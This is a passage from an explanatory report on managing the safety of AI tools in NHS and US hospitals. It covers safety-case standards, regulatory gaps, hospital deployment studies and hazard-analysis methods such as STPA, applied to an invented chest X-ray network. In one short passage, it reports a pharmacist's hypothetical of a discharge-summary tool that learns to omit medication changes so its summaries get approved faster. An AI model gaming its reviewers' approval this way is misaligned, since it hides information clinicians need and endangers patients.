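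For example, the manufacturer of the chest X-ray tool might identify the hazard that an image never reaches the tool and the radiologist assumes that no flag means the tool found nothing. The manufacturer can make the software display "not analysed", but it has to transfer responsibility for making sure someone sees the message to the hospital. The hospital might train its radiologists and have someone search each evening for images without a result. If nobody at the hospital reads that page of the manufacturer's report, the report will list a control that nobody has put in place.

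The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* identifies 34 potential hazards and classes nine of them as implementation issues, which deployers can inherit. A national body's endorsement does not relieve the deployer either. NHS Digital's clinical safety group endorsed the safety work behind a shared specification for decision-support software, but NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* states that this transfers no risk to the group. The manufacturer and the deployer remain responsible for managing the risk.

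### Five sound assessments and one queue

The standards divide the work between one manufacturer and one deployer, but several deployers may share the consequences. In the invented region, the shared scanners had ten spare slots a week before the tool added 20 weekly requests, four from each of Hospitals A to E. Each hospital can correctly write in its safety case that its four extra requests will fit into the spare slots. But if three or more hospitals use the tool, their combined requests will exceed the spare slots and cause a lasting queue.

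Each of the five assessments is sound for its own hospital, but none covers the shared queue. Hospital F writes no assessment because it is not deploying anything, yet its patients wait as long as those at the other hospitals. Neither standard requires anyone to write a safety case for the region.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* summarises 11 focus groups that it held in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups identified important gaps in the standards, including AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and collaboration across organisations. They also wanted the standards to remain mandatory and concluded that no existing standard could adequately replace them.

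NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In the questionnaire, NHS England asked whether the standards should extend to integration with other companies' systems and accountability for risks that transfer across systems. It also asked how to apply the standards when several organisations deploy similar technology. NHS England has promised a report with its proposed approach but had not published it by early October 2026, so the 2018 versions still apply.

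The standards are usually called mandatory, although the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law now allow for a stricter duty to comply and for duties on IT suppliers, and NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers.

### How many safety cases exist?

Most digital products in NHS hospitals seem to have no safety case. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the deployments with usable answers, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. In a typical NHS trust, about a quarter of deployments had both.

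These figures cover all digital health technology, and the study does not separate out AI. They also count documents, so they do not show that 70% of the products are dangerous. A group of NHS clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that some serious software faults stayed hidden for seven or nine years. A document does not prove that a product is safe either, and Oskrochi and colleagues note that some organisations had barely altered a template or had adopted another organisation's safety case without fitting it to their own circumstances. At least two of the study's four authors sell clinical safety services, so their recommendations call for some caution, but the data came from the NHS organisations themselves.

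Lack of staff time explains part of the problem. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that a follow-up analysis by the same researchers found an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers per NHS trust. Trusts in the original study reported an average of 107 products each. At those averages, each full-time officer would cover about 82 products, with fewer than three working days a year for each. The actual time is probably shorter, because many officers also have another job.

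Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the organisation Patient Safety Learning, makes a different criticism in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026). He thinks the standards are the right instrument, but that in practice organisations complete them as paperwork to satisfy procurement. More officers would help with the shortage of time, but they would help less with this problem unless they also had the authority to delay a purchase.

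### Where device regulation stops

Many AI products in hospitals never needed approval as medical devices. In 2026 the MHRA published guidance on ambient voice technology. HTN reports that the guidance mainly distinguishes products that qualify as medical devices from those that do not because they are intended only to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of products that do not qualify to think carefully about what information and practices they need for safe deployment.

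Combined with the scope of the DCB standards, as Shahidipour describes it, this produces an uneven pattern in England:

| Product | Medical device rules | DCB standards |
|---|---|---|
| Voice tool that only drafts notes and letters for review | No | Yes |
| Drug interaction checker inside a prescribing system | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnostic software that is not part of a health IT system | Yes | No |
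| Software built into an X-ray machine | Yes | No |

A hospital has less right to information about the products in the last two rows. Device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that lets them keep their risk file private. They have to disclose only the risks that remain, in the instructions, manual or labelling. A DCB0129 safety case report, by contrast, must go to the deployer.

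The scope of the DCB standards is disputed. Oskrochi and colleagues read the original definition as covering any product that provides electronic information for health and social care, whether or not it is a medical device, and note that official guidance later added narrower wording. NHS England's consultation asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software in the United States is not a medical device if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals; it displays or analyses medical information; it supports a health professional's decision; and it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, to say that it does not intend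 to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The chest X-ray tool would be a device under this law because it analyses images, but software that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug might not be.

Both countries leave some software outside device regulation on the understanding that a clinician will review its output. Whether the clinician can do so depends on the hospital. A doctor with 40 drafts to approve and half a minute for each can hardly review them in practice, even if the law treats the doctor as having the opportunity. In the Annie case, a review of this kind failed to catch a false diagnosis of diabetes, although Annie was summarising documents rather than speech.

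### What hospitals do in practice

England's AI Diagnostic Fund shows how much work can remain after a product is ready for sale. In 2023 NHS England committed £21 million to AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 NHS trusts across 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay and colleagues (2025) evaluated the early stages in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England*, using mixed methods that included interviews with hospital staff and suppliers.

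Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools in patient care. Clinical staff had little time for the project, some did not understand AI or were sceptical of it, and suppliers had to connect their products to old IT systems that differed between hospitals. Dedicated project managers and shared expertise within the networks helped. The study covered purchase and early use, so it cannot show whether patients did better, but it does show that hospitals found it hard to create the conditions for using AI. The government has since pledged £20 million to extend AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029.

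A hospital that uses an AI product can test it on its own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with stronger finances, and hospitals that built their own models, were more likely to run these checks. Hospitals that buy models because they lack the staff to build them may also lack the staff to test them.

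In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, the US government's health IT office reported higher figures from the 2024 survey. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two analyses may have counted partial checks differently. Both rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes after testing one model once on a few hundred patients. The percentages also do not show what hospitals did when a model failed.

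Statistical tests also leave out the staff effort that makes a model useful. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in its emergency department to estimate patients' risk of sepsis. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients, instead of the scores going straight to the doctors.

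These calls were delicate because nurses do not usually tell doctors what to diagnose, and these nurses were phoning about patients they were not treating, based on a score that neither they nor the doctors could fully explain. They learned to look through the patient's record first, choose a good moment and phrase the warning in a way that a busy doctor would accept. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new tool had disrupted established ways of working and the nurses had to mend them. McCradden and colleagues cite Elish's research as showing that the system's effectiveness relied heavily on these nurses.

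An ethnographic study of one hospital cannot measure how many patients the nurses' work saved. Still, Duke's results would be a poor guide for another hospital that installed the same model without such nurses. A comparison of software prices would also leave out the cost of the nurses' time.

### Is AI a new problem?

The argument so far also applies to software without machine learning. An ordinary booking system can pass its tests and still fail in a hospital with old computers and tired staff. On one view, most failures of AI in health care are familiar failures of health software, and hospitals mainly need to do properly what they should already have been doing.

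Good evidence supports this view. Oskrochi and colleagues list serious failures that they do not attribute to AI. Besides the errors in breast screening and QRISK2, they include an electronic health record system made by Cerner that sent clinical orders, such as referrals and requests for medication, to the wrong places. Nobody carried out these orders, which led to at least 149 events that harmed patients. Products that do use machine learning often fail in similarly ordinary ways. Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed the 266 US reports about machine-learning devices mentioned earlier and found that problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. But such reports probably favour visible faults, because a radiologist is more likely to notice an image that fails to load than a cancer that the software missed.

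In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), Yvette Khozam, an NHS pharmacist who works on electronic prescribing, argues that the DCB standards assume software behaves consistently, testing reveals all the risks, and use will match the tests. She thinks AI breaks all three assumptions. She imagines a discharge summary tool that learns to leave out medication changes because shorter summaries get through review faster.

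That example applies only to products that learn from how quickly staff approve their work, and many products change only when the supplier updates them. The Cerner case shows that ordinary software did not fully meet the three assumptions either. But Khozam is right that some difficulties are worse with learned models, and three of them directly affect whether an approved product leads to safe care.

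A model's results depend on the local population. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those it flags will have it. Where only 2% have it, the share falls to about 15%. This is true of any laboratory test, and doctors know how to allow for it. But a learned model's sensitivity and specificity may also change between hospitals, because it may have picked up habits of the hospitals that supplied its training data, such as when their doctors order blood tests. The developer may not know which habits it picked up. Performance can then vary from one hospital to another, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model.

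An AI product can also become less accurate while its software stays the same. A model that recognises pneumonia may get worse when the hospital replaces its X-ray machines or a new infection arrives, whereas a calculator that works out a dose from a patient's weight will still be correct in five years. Conventional risk formulas such as QRISK2 also become less accurate over time, but a formula with a dozen visible factors is easier to inspect and correct than a model with millions of parameters.

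Updates are the usual remedy for drift, but a new version may correct one error and introduce another. Khozam warns that background upgrades can change a model's behaviour without clinicians knowing. The commission that advised the MHRA thought that AI models need regular updates to stay safe, and that the present rules do not make this easy. The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, though without any immediate change in the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

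Even if regulators authorised updates faster, hospitals would still have to do their own safety work on each one. If a supplier releases a new version every month, a safety officer with fewer than three days a year for each product has less than two hours per version. In that time the officer would have to find out what has changed, test it on local cases and revise the hospital's safety case.

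## How can hazards be analysed across levels?

Before looking for hazards, a safety officer has to decide how much of the health service to examine. Engineers call this limit the system boundary. She will miss most of the ways the software can harm patients if she examines only the software itself, but she will never finish if she tries to examine everything that affects their care.

### Where to draw the boundary

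In the invented chest X-ray network, analysts could choose any of four boundaries, and each would leave something out.

| Boundary | Included | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Cancers the tool fails to flag, false alarms, poor results on images from some machines | Whether a radiologist sees the flag or believes it |
| The ward or department | Radiologists' workload, unread flags, images that never reach the tool | Whether the patient gets a CT scan |
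| The hospital | The hospital's own CT requests, records and follow-up | Requests from other hospitals that use the same scanners |
| The regional network | The shared queue, the platform, the cancer clinic, patients at Hospitals F and G | Faults that appear only in other regions, and decisions about national funding and rules |

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a safety analysis should cover the people, organisations and rules around an AI model. One of his examples is software that predicts crime. If officers already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. This can happen even when developers have adjusted the model to pass a statistical test of fairness. An analysis of the model alone would miss the problem,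 because the bias comes partly from how the police use it. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts that concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk.

The practical objection is that a boundary drawn this way gives no obvious place to stop. The wait for a CT scan depends on how many radiographers the region employs, which depends on pay, training places and immigration rules, and nobody can analyse all of that. Dobbe proposes including the conditions that designers have some control over and looking to the surrounding institutions to control the rest. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) illustrates the limit with a company repairing a roof, which can fence that roof but not the neighbour's.

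This rule works less well when the analysts belong to one of several independent organisations. Each of the five hospitals that use the tool could reasonably leave the shared CT queue outside the boundary of its analysis, as it could in its safety case.

Analysts of a health service would do better to start with the patient's route, in this case from X-ray to diagnosis. They would include every organisation that can lengthen or shorten the route by changing what it does, and would take pay and immigration rules as given. They can still divide the work, as Rismani and colleagues did by drawing three smaller boundaries for each system they studied and tracking the instructions and information that passed between them.

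### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributes accidents to inadequate control of hazards, and she applies this account to health care in *Safety-III*. Controls include equipment design, procedures, training, supervision and regulation. Many investigators instead look for a chain of events that leads back to a broken part or a person's mistake, but Leveson thinks such chains explain too little in complex systems.

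Leveson separates safety from reliability. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but it is safe to fire only in the desert. Similarly, an AI tool could flag the same share of X-rays every week and still do harm if the region's scanners cannot take the extra patients it flags.

A controller is a person, organisation or machine that acts to keep something within limits. Dobbe says it needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process it controls, and a model of that process, meaning an understanding of how it works and what state it is in. In the invented warfarin case, the clinic monitoring the patient had the goal of keeping his blood's clotting in a safe range, and it could change his dose and test his blood. But its model of his condition was out of date because nobody had told the clinic about the antibiotic.

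Leveson describes a real case with a similar gap. A patient was harmed because a nurse did not give a drug before surgery. A conventional investigation might have called this omission the root cause and stopped there. But the nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug in their routine conversation before surgery because they had never needed to. The electronic record did not specify who should give it, and everyone assumed somebody else had.

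The same thing happened three times before anyone investigated it in this way. Changing the handover conversation might have helped the next patient, but disciplining the nurse would not have, because the next patient's nurse would have had the same information.

### STPA on the chest X-ray network

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, is a method for using this account to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. Analysts repeat its four steps as the system changes. The network and the entries below are invented.

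The analysts begin by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent. Here these might be that a patient dies or becomes more seriously ill because of a late diagnosis, and that a patient suffers harm from a test she did not need. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: a patient with a suspicious X-ray has waited more than two weeks for a CT scan, and nobody is dealing with the delay;
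- H2: no radiologist has looked at a suspicious X-ray;
- H3: a patient is about to have a scan that she does not need.

Cancer itself is not on the list, because none of these organisations controls whether a patient has it. The analysts turn each hazard into a requirement that somebody has to enforce. For H1, somebody has to notice every patient who passes two weeks and act.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what they learn in return. In this network it runs from the ministry to the radiologist:

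| Controller | What it does | What it learns in return |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry (Department of Health and Social Care) | Sets targets and budgets | National waiting times |
| National programme | Pays for the tool, with conditions | Number of X-rays processed |
| Medical device regulator | Allows the tool on the market or removes it | Reports from the manufacturer and hospitals |
| Manufacturer | Updates the tool | Complaints and performance data |
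| Hospital board | Decides whether to use the tool and how many staff to employ | Reports from departments |
| Radiology manager | Decides who reviews flags, and how soon | Number of flags reviewed |
| Radiologist | Requests a CT scan | The image, the flag and earlier results |
| Managers of the shared scanners | Accept requests, return them and set their order | Length of the queue |

A diagram would show more than this table because it would have arrows. *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) includes a diagram for the United States that covers regulators, insurers, standards bodies, software companies, hospital managers, clinicians and patients. In a diagram of the X-ray network, the managers of the scanners would sit beside the hospitals rather than under them. STPA could reveal the hazard of the growing queue because an analyst who looked for an arrow carrying all five hospitals'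 forecasts of extra requests to those managers would not find one.

The AI tool's place in the diagram depends on local rules. If radiologists can ignore a flag, the tool only supplies information. If a hospital requires a CT request for every flag, the tool in effect makes the decision and the radiologist carries it out. Rismani and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies. The system would partly control doctors' decisions if a hospital required them to use it.

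Feedback can also mislead. Leveson cites industries in which agencies or insurers rewarded groups for having few accidents and incidents. Staff hid minor events, so nobody investigated them, and serious accidents increased while reported incidents fell. A ministry that praised hospitals for reporting few AI incidents might get the same result.

In the third step, the analysts take each action and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check.

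| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A radiologist sees a faint shadow but does not request a CT scan, because the tool has not flagged it |
| Somebody takes it when they should not | A radiologist requests a scan for a shadow that last month's scan has already explained |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A radiologist sends a CT request before the patient has had a blood test that the scanners' managers require |
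| It stops too soon or goes on too long | After a quiet month, a hospital stops its evening search for images that never reached the tool |

A full entry specifies who acts, what the action is, which of the four possibilities applies, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter because the same action is usually safe in other circumstances. For example, sending a CT request early is good if the blood test is already in the record.

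The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about and lead to harm. The CT request sent too early gives a scenario in which every organisation follows its own rules:

1. Before the tool arrived, Hospital B reported a suspicious X-ray to the patient's general practitioner (GP), who arranged a test of kidney function and then requested the scan. Radiologists now request scans for flagged patients themselves, which saves a week.
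2. The managers of the scanners accept only requests that come with a recent kidney test, because the dye used in the scan can harm people with weak kidneys. They return other requests to the doctor named in the booking system.
3. The booking system takes that name from the original X-ray order, so the returned request goes to the GP.
4. The practice's rule is that whoever orders a scan deals with any problems, so staff file the notice.
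5. Hospital B counts a request as complete once a radiologist has sent it.
6. The patient, who has been told to wait for a letter, telephones after seven weeks. She has lung cancer, and it has spread.

Every rule here has a good reason, and the AI tool correctly flagged the X-ray. The harm came from two gaps in control. The radiologists wrongly believed the scan was booked, and they received no information that could correct them. An analyst could find both gaps in advance by asking, for each action in the table, how the person who took it would know whether it had worked.

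Leveson ranks remedies by what they do to a hazard. The best remedy eliminates it, the next best makes it less frequent, and the last resort limits the damage. Hospital B could test the patient's kidney function before it sends the request, so that no request is incomplete. The managers of the scanners could return requests to the radiologist who sent them. Or someone at Hospital B could check each week for flagged patients who have no scan date. The weekly check would also catch delays with other causes, so it would be worth having even if the hospital adopted the earlier kidney test.

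In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a more traditional method, analysts examine how each component could fail and what would follow. FMEA would work well for finding out what happens if the platform loses an image. It would be less likely to reveal this scenario, in which no component fails, although a careful team could still think of it. Leveson notes that health care is adopting forms of FMEA just as other industries are abandoning it.

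### Mapping causes after an accident

STPA can also guide an investigation, but AcciMap, which Rasmussen based on his six levels, is simpler and was designed for that purpose. Investigators start from the harm and place each decision or condition that contributed to it on the level where it arose. They then draw arrows from causes to effects.

For the patient at Hospital B, the bottom of the map would show a request without a kidney test. Higher up, the map would show the practice's filing of the notice, the scanner managers' rule on returned requests and the hospital's decision to let radiologists request scans. If Hospital B had made that decision to meet a national target for faster diagnosis, the target would go at the top. An inquiry limited to the practice staff would miss most of this.

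An AcciMap is quicker to read than an STPA diagram, and people without engineering training can usually follow it. Every item on an AcciMap is also supposed to have contributed to actual harm, whereas STPA produces a long list of things that might go wrong, many of which never will. But an AcciMap covers only the causes of one accident. It would not show that Hospital C might stop searching for lost images, because that has not yet hurt anyone. The arrows also depend on the investigators' judgement, so two teams could reasonably draw different maps.

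Carl Macrae, who studies risk at the University of Nottingham, offers categories to search for hazards instead of a diagram. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) derives them from 48 reports on a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. When it recognised an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, a function meant to prevent needless braking delayed any action by one second. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she had been looking away from the road for about a third of the drive. The company had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one.

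Macrae sorted the causes into five sources of risk. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Source of risk | Where it comes from | A pattern Macrae identifies | Possible example in health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Connections between parts of the system | Failures spread quickly from one function to another | A false diagnosis passes from one record to several services |
| Organisational | How people organise and supervise work | Staff cannot see what the automation is doing | Radiologists do not know that the tool has been offline since morning |
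| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | A technical feature hides a hazard | An image the tool could not read looks the same as one it cleared |
| Epistemic | What people know, and how they come to know it | Use grows faster than the capacity to learn from it | A hospital receives monthly updates and reviews incidents once a year |
| Cultural | Shared values and habits | People pursue a narrow public measure of success | A hospital celebrates the number of X-rays processed and does not check waiting times |

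*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) applies these categories to health care. It draws on 40 interviews, held between August 2019 and August 2021, with 35 people who worked with AI in the English health system. Seventeen were regulators or set national standards, seven worked for technology companies, nine were clinicians or managers, and two were experts, one of whom represented patients. Five of the regulators gave two interviews. The interviewees described risks of all five kinds. They also described sources of resilience, or ways people and organisations can counter those risks, and Macrae added these to his framework.

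The study is useful mainly as a guide to where one might look for risks. It does not show how common any of them are, because it is based on views and experiences, not incident counts. It also does not test whether five is the right number of categories, because Macrae sorted the interviews into those five from the start. Only one interviewee spoke for patients, and the interviews ended before hospitals began using large language models to write notes.

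The cultural and epistemic categories cover how colleagues influence one another or reach decisions together, which STPA handles awkwardly. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA can miss these interactions when it describes all relationships as control and feedback. For example, a control diagram cannot easily show that a radiologist has stopped questioning flags because a respected senior colleague trusts them.

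### Tests on AI, and what they cost

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to three AI systems, two of them medical. The first was the sepsis warning system, which developers in the Netherlands were designing. The second, under development in Canada, was software that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, without anyone approving each dose. The third was a group of text-to-image programs that artists use to plan videos.

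The lead researcher carried out all three analyses, but the amount of information behind each varied a lot. For the sepsis system, she had one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin software, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the picture generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She checked the hazards she found against published research and with experts.

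The researchers could use all four steps with some changes, and the third needed the fewest. In the first, they widened the list of losses to include others, such as loss of privacy and of a patient's comfort and independence. In the fourth, they added scenarios that standard STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what an AI system does faster than its safeguards can adapt.

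According to the study of the sepsis system, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) found a hazard that a test of the model's accuracy or fairness would miss. Even if the model performed acceptably, a doctor who misunderstood an alert could make the wrong diagnosis. That is true, but experienced doctors could probably have identified this hazard without STPA. The study shows that STPA can be applied to AI, but it did not compare STPA with any other method, so it does not show whether STPA finds more hazards than the alternatives.

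A University of York project, summarised in the university's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, tried three other methods on pumps that deliver drugs into a vein in intensive care. It covered four scenarios with different degrees of automation. One method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps how people actually do a job and how variation in one task affects others. The other two were a method that predicts human errors and NHS Digital's approach to clinical safety. Mark Sujan's interviews about an AI insulin pump were part of the same project.

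The York team treated the three methods as complementary. It recommended analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or clinical system, which supports a wide boundary. Its other recommendations cover the handover of control between staff and the pump, and training to maintain the skills clinicians will need when the pump cannot handle a situation.

The closest thing to an analysis of a whole health system is a study by Leveson's team for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The team applied STPA to the way laboratory results move around American health care, not to AI. According to *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (2023), the researchers interviewed fifty people from federal agencies, insurers, software companies, laboratories, clinical practice and patient groups, among others. MIT's *Improving patient safety using principles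 of aerospace engineering* reports that the study took a year and identified hundreds of hazards, including results sent to the wrong patients and samples transported with no guarantee that they were kept at the right temperature. The team concluded that nobody understood how the whole system worked.

That is an impressive yield, but most hospitals would not have the staff time to repeat the analysis. Suppose a regional network has ten controllers with five actions each, and each action can be unsafe in four ways. Analysts would have 200 possibilities to consider. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks for one person, before anyone had written a scenario. A clinical safety officer with fewer than three days a year for each product could not finish even this step. If a region did the analysis once for all its hospitals, the workload would be much more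 manageable, and the analysis would also have a better system boundary.

The result also depends on the analysts' skill and choices. A team that sees only a software problem can leave out the practice manager and the scanner bookings without breaking any rule of the method. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists, which would increase the cost further.

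No study described here gave the same AI product to two separate teams, one using STPA and one using another method. Even if one had, the team that listed more hazards would not necessarily have done the better analysis, because some of those hazards might be trivial or impossible. A stronger test would be to give both teams a product that has already failed somewhere, without telling them how, and see which team predicts the failure.

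### Learning from success

Leveson's main opponent is Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher who proposed "Safety-II". He calls efforts to make as few things as possible go wrong "Safety-I", and argues that safety should instead mean that as many things as possible go right. Because accidents are rare, he recommends studying everyday work, in which people constantly adjust to shortages and surprises and usually succeed.

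Leveson thinks that defining safety as things going right confuses it with success in general. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota, which counts as going right, while releasing more poison into the environment. Similarly, a hospital could read more X-rays than ever while more patients wait too long for a scan. She also denies that prevention is a new idea, since hospitals have long sterilised their instruments to prevent outbreaks.

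Her most important argument is that people can wrongly infer from past success that a system is safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, hundreds of times before a design flaw gave a patient a massive overdose. Staff who skip a check and see no harm come to believe the check is unnecessary. Managers can make the same mistake when a shared AI model runs for a long time without apparent problems.

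Yet Leveson's own case of the missing drug partly supports Hollnagel. To understand why the nurse did not give the drug, investigators had to know that nurses normally didn't give it and that this usually worked. Similarly, an analyst who relied on the official procedure for the sepsis tool at Duke University Hospital would have missed the nurses' repair work.

The two sides differ less about what analysts should do than their language suggests. Like Hollnagel, Leveson wants systems that let people adapt, and the York researchers combined Hollnagel's method, FRAM, with a search for errors. The two sides disagree about whether watching work go well can show that a system is safe. Leveson's view that it cannot is stronger, because observers can see only the conditions that have already occurred.

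Leveson makes a related criticism of high-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Its supporters attribute the low accident rates to habits such as worrying about small failures and letting the person who knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. Leveson argues that the theory wrongly equates reliability with safety, and that organisations which followed its principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

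Two disasters are weak evidence against the theory unless we also know how many organisations followed it without a disaster. Leveson also helped to invent the method she is comparing with its rivals. Her distinction between reliability and safety still matters in health care, where government agencies have taken up high-reliability ideas, because a hospital can harm patients by reliably following a bad procedure.

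### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and tight coupling means that each step quickly sets off the next, so people have little time to intervene. On this view, extra safeguards can make things worse because they add parts that can interact. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) summarise part of his reasoning in *Unsafe at any AUC*, if the designers had foreseen the failure, they would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it.

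If Perrow is right, no hazard analysis can be complete, and a health service should put more effort into loosening the connections between its parts. Much of health care is already loosely coupled. The queue for CT scans, for example, takes weeks to build up, which gives managers time to act if they are watching it. AI agents that reserve every rehabilitation bed in the region within minutes would give them no time. Holding each reservation for an hour before confirming it would slow discharges slightly, but a person could spot the problem during that hour.

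Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew of the hazards before a disaster, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold.

The history of the Epic Sepsis Model fits this account better than Perrow's, because many organisations were still using the original version years after researchers published its poor results. Hindsight makes such cases look clearer than they were, because investigators look for the warning that came true and rarely count the ones that didn't. But if Kroll and colleagues are even partly right, a better method of finding hazards will achieve little unless somebody has the power and motive to act on them.

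### Remedies without a single controller

STPA comes from engineering, where one organisation can often order a redesign. Leveson's favourite comparison is aviation, which also involves many companies, but aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. They grounded the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet for well over a year after two crashes. A medical device regulator could remove the chest X-ray tool from the market, but it cannot tell a general practice how to handle returned scan requests.

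The study of laboratory data ran into this difficulty. John Thomas, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), gave the example that American laboratories are not required to check that doctors have received their patients' results. A single laboratory could start asking for confirmation, but it could not make thousands of independent doctors reply.

The *SHIELD Topic#2 Meeting Notes* (2024) from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) record the frustration this causes. In written comments, one participant who works on laboratory data called a control analysis presented at the meeting "very abstract". The participant wrote that people had known for years where the problems were and had workable standards, but that federal agencies needed to make those standards compulsory.

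This objection is strongest for remedies that need many organisations to agree. In the scenario, Hospital B could start testing patients' kidneys immediately without anyone else's agreement, and the managers of the scanners could change where they return requests almost as easily. The growing queue is much harder to fix. Five hospitals would have to accept a common limit on extra requests, or somebody would have to pay for more scanning, and each hospital would do best if the other four made the sacrifice. Analysts can make their findings more useful by noting beside each remedy which organisations would have to act and whether any would lose by it.

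## Who is accountable when a patient is harmed?

When a cancer diagnosis comes too late, the patient or her family may want someone to explain what went wrong and face the consequences, and they may also need money. The person morally to blame may not be the one legally required to pay compensation. Both responsibilities are hard to assign when an AI product has several suppliers and many users.

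### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each contribution may be too small, too distant from the harm or too poorly informed to justify blame. Thompson argued that individual officials can still be to blame, and that people should judge them by their own part in the outcome rather than automatically blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation.

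The shared CT queue in the invented X-ray network shows why it is difficult to divide responsibility for a delay. Hospitals A to E each send four extra patients a week to scanners that have ten spare slots a week, and after 26 weeks every patient waits 26 days. If only Hospital A had adopted the tool, there would be no lasting queue, so its managers can say that four requests a week do no harm. But if only Hospital A had held back, the wait would be about 16 days, so its requests added about ten days. Both calculations apply equally to the other four hospitals. The five contributions therefore add up to zero by the first method and about 52 days by the second, which is twice the actual wait.

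Philosophers commonly hold that someone can be blamed for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. However, a person can still be blamed if they lacked control because they were reckless or lacked understanding because they were negligent.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, applied these conditions to the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London that recommends treatment for sepsis. It analyses 48 items from a patient's record and, for each four-hour period, suggests doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. At the time, its developers had tested it only on past cases.

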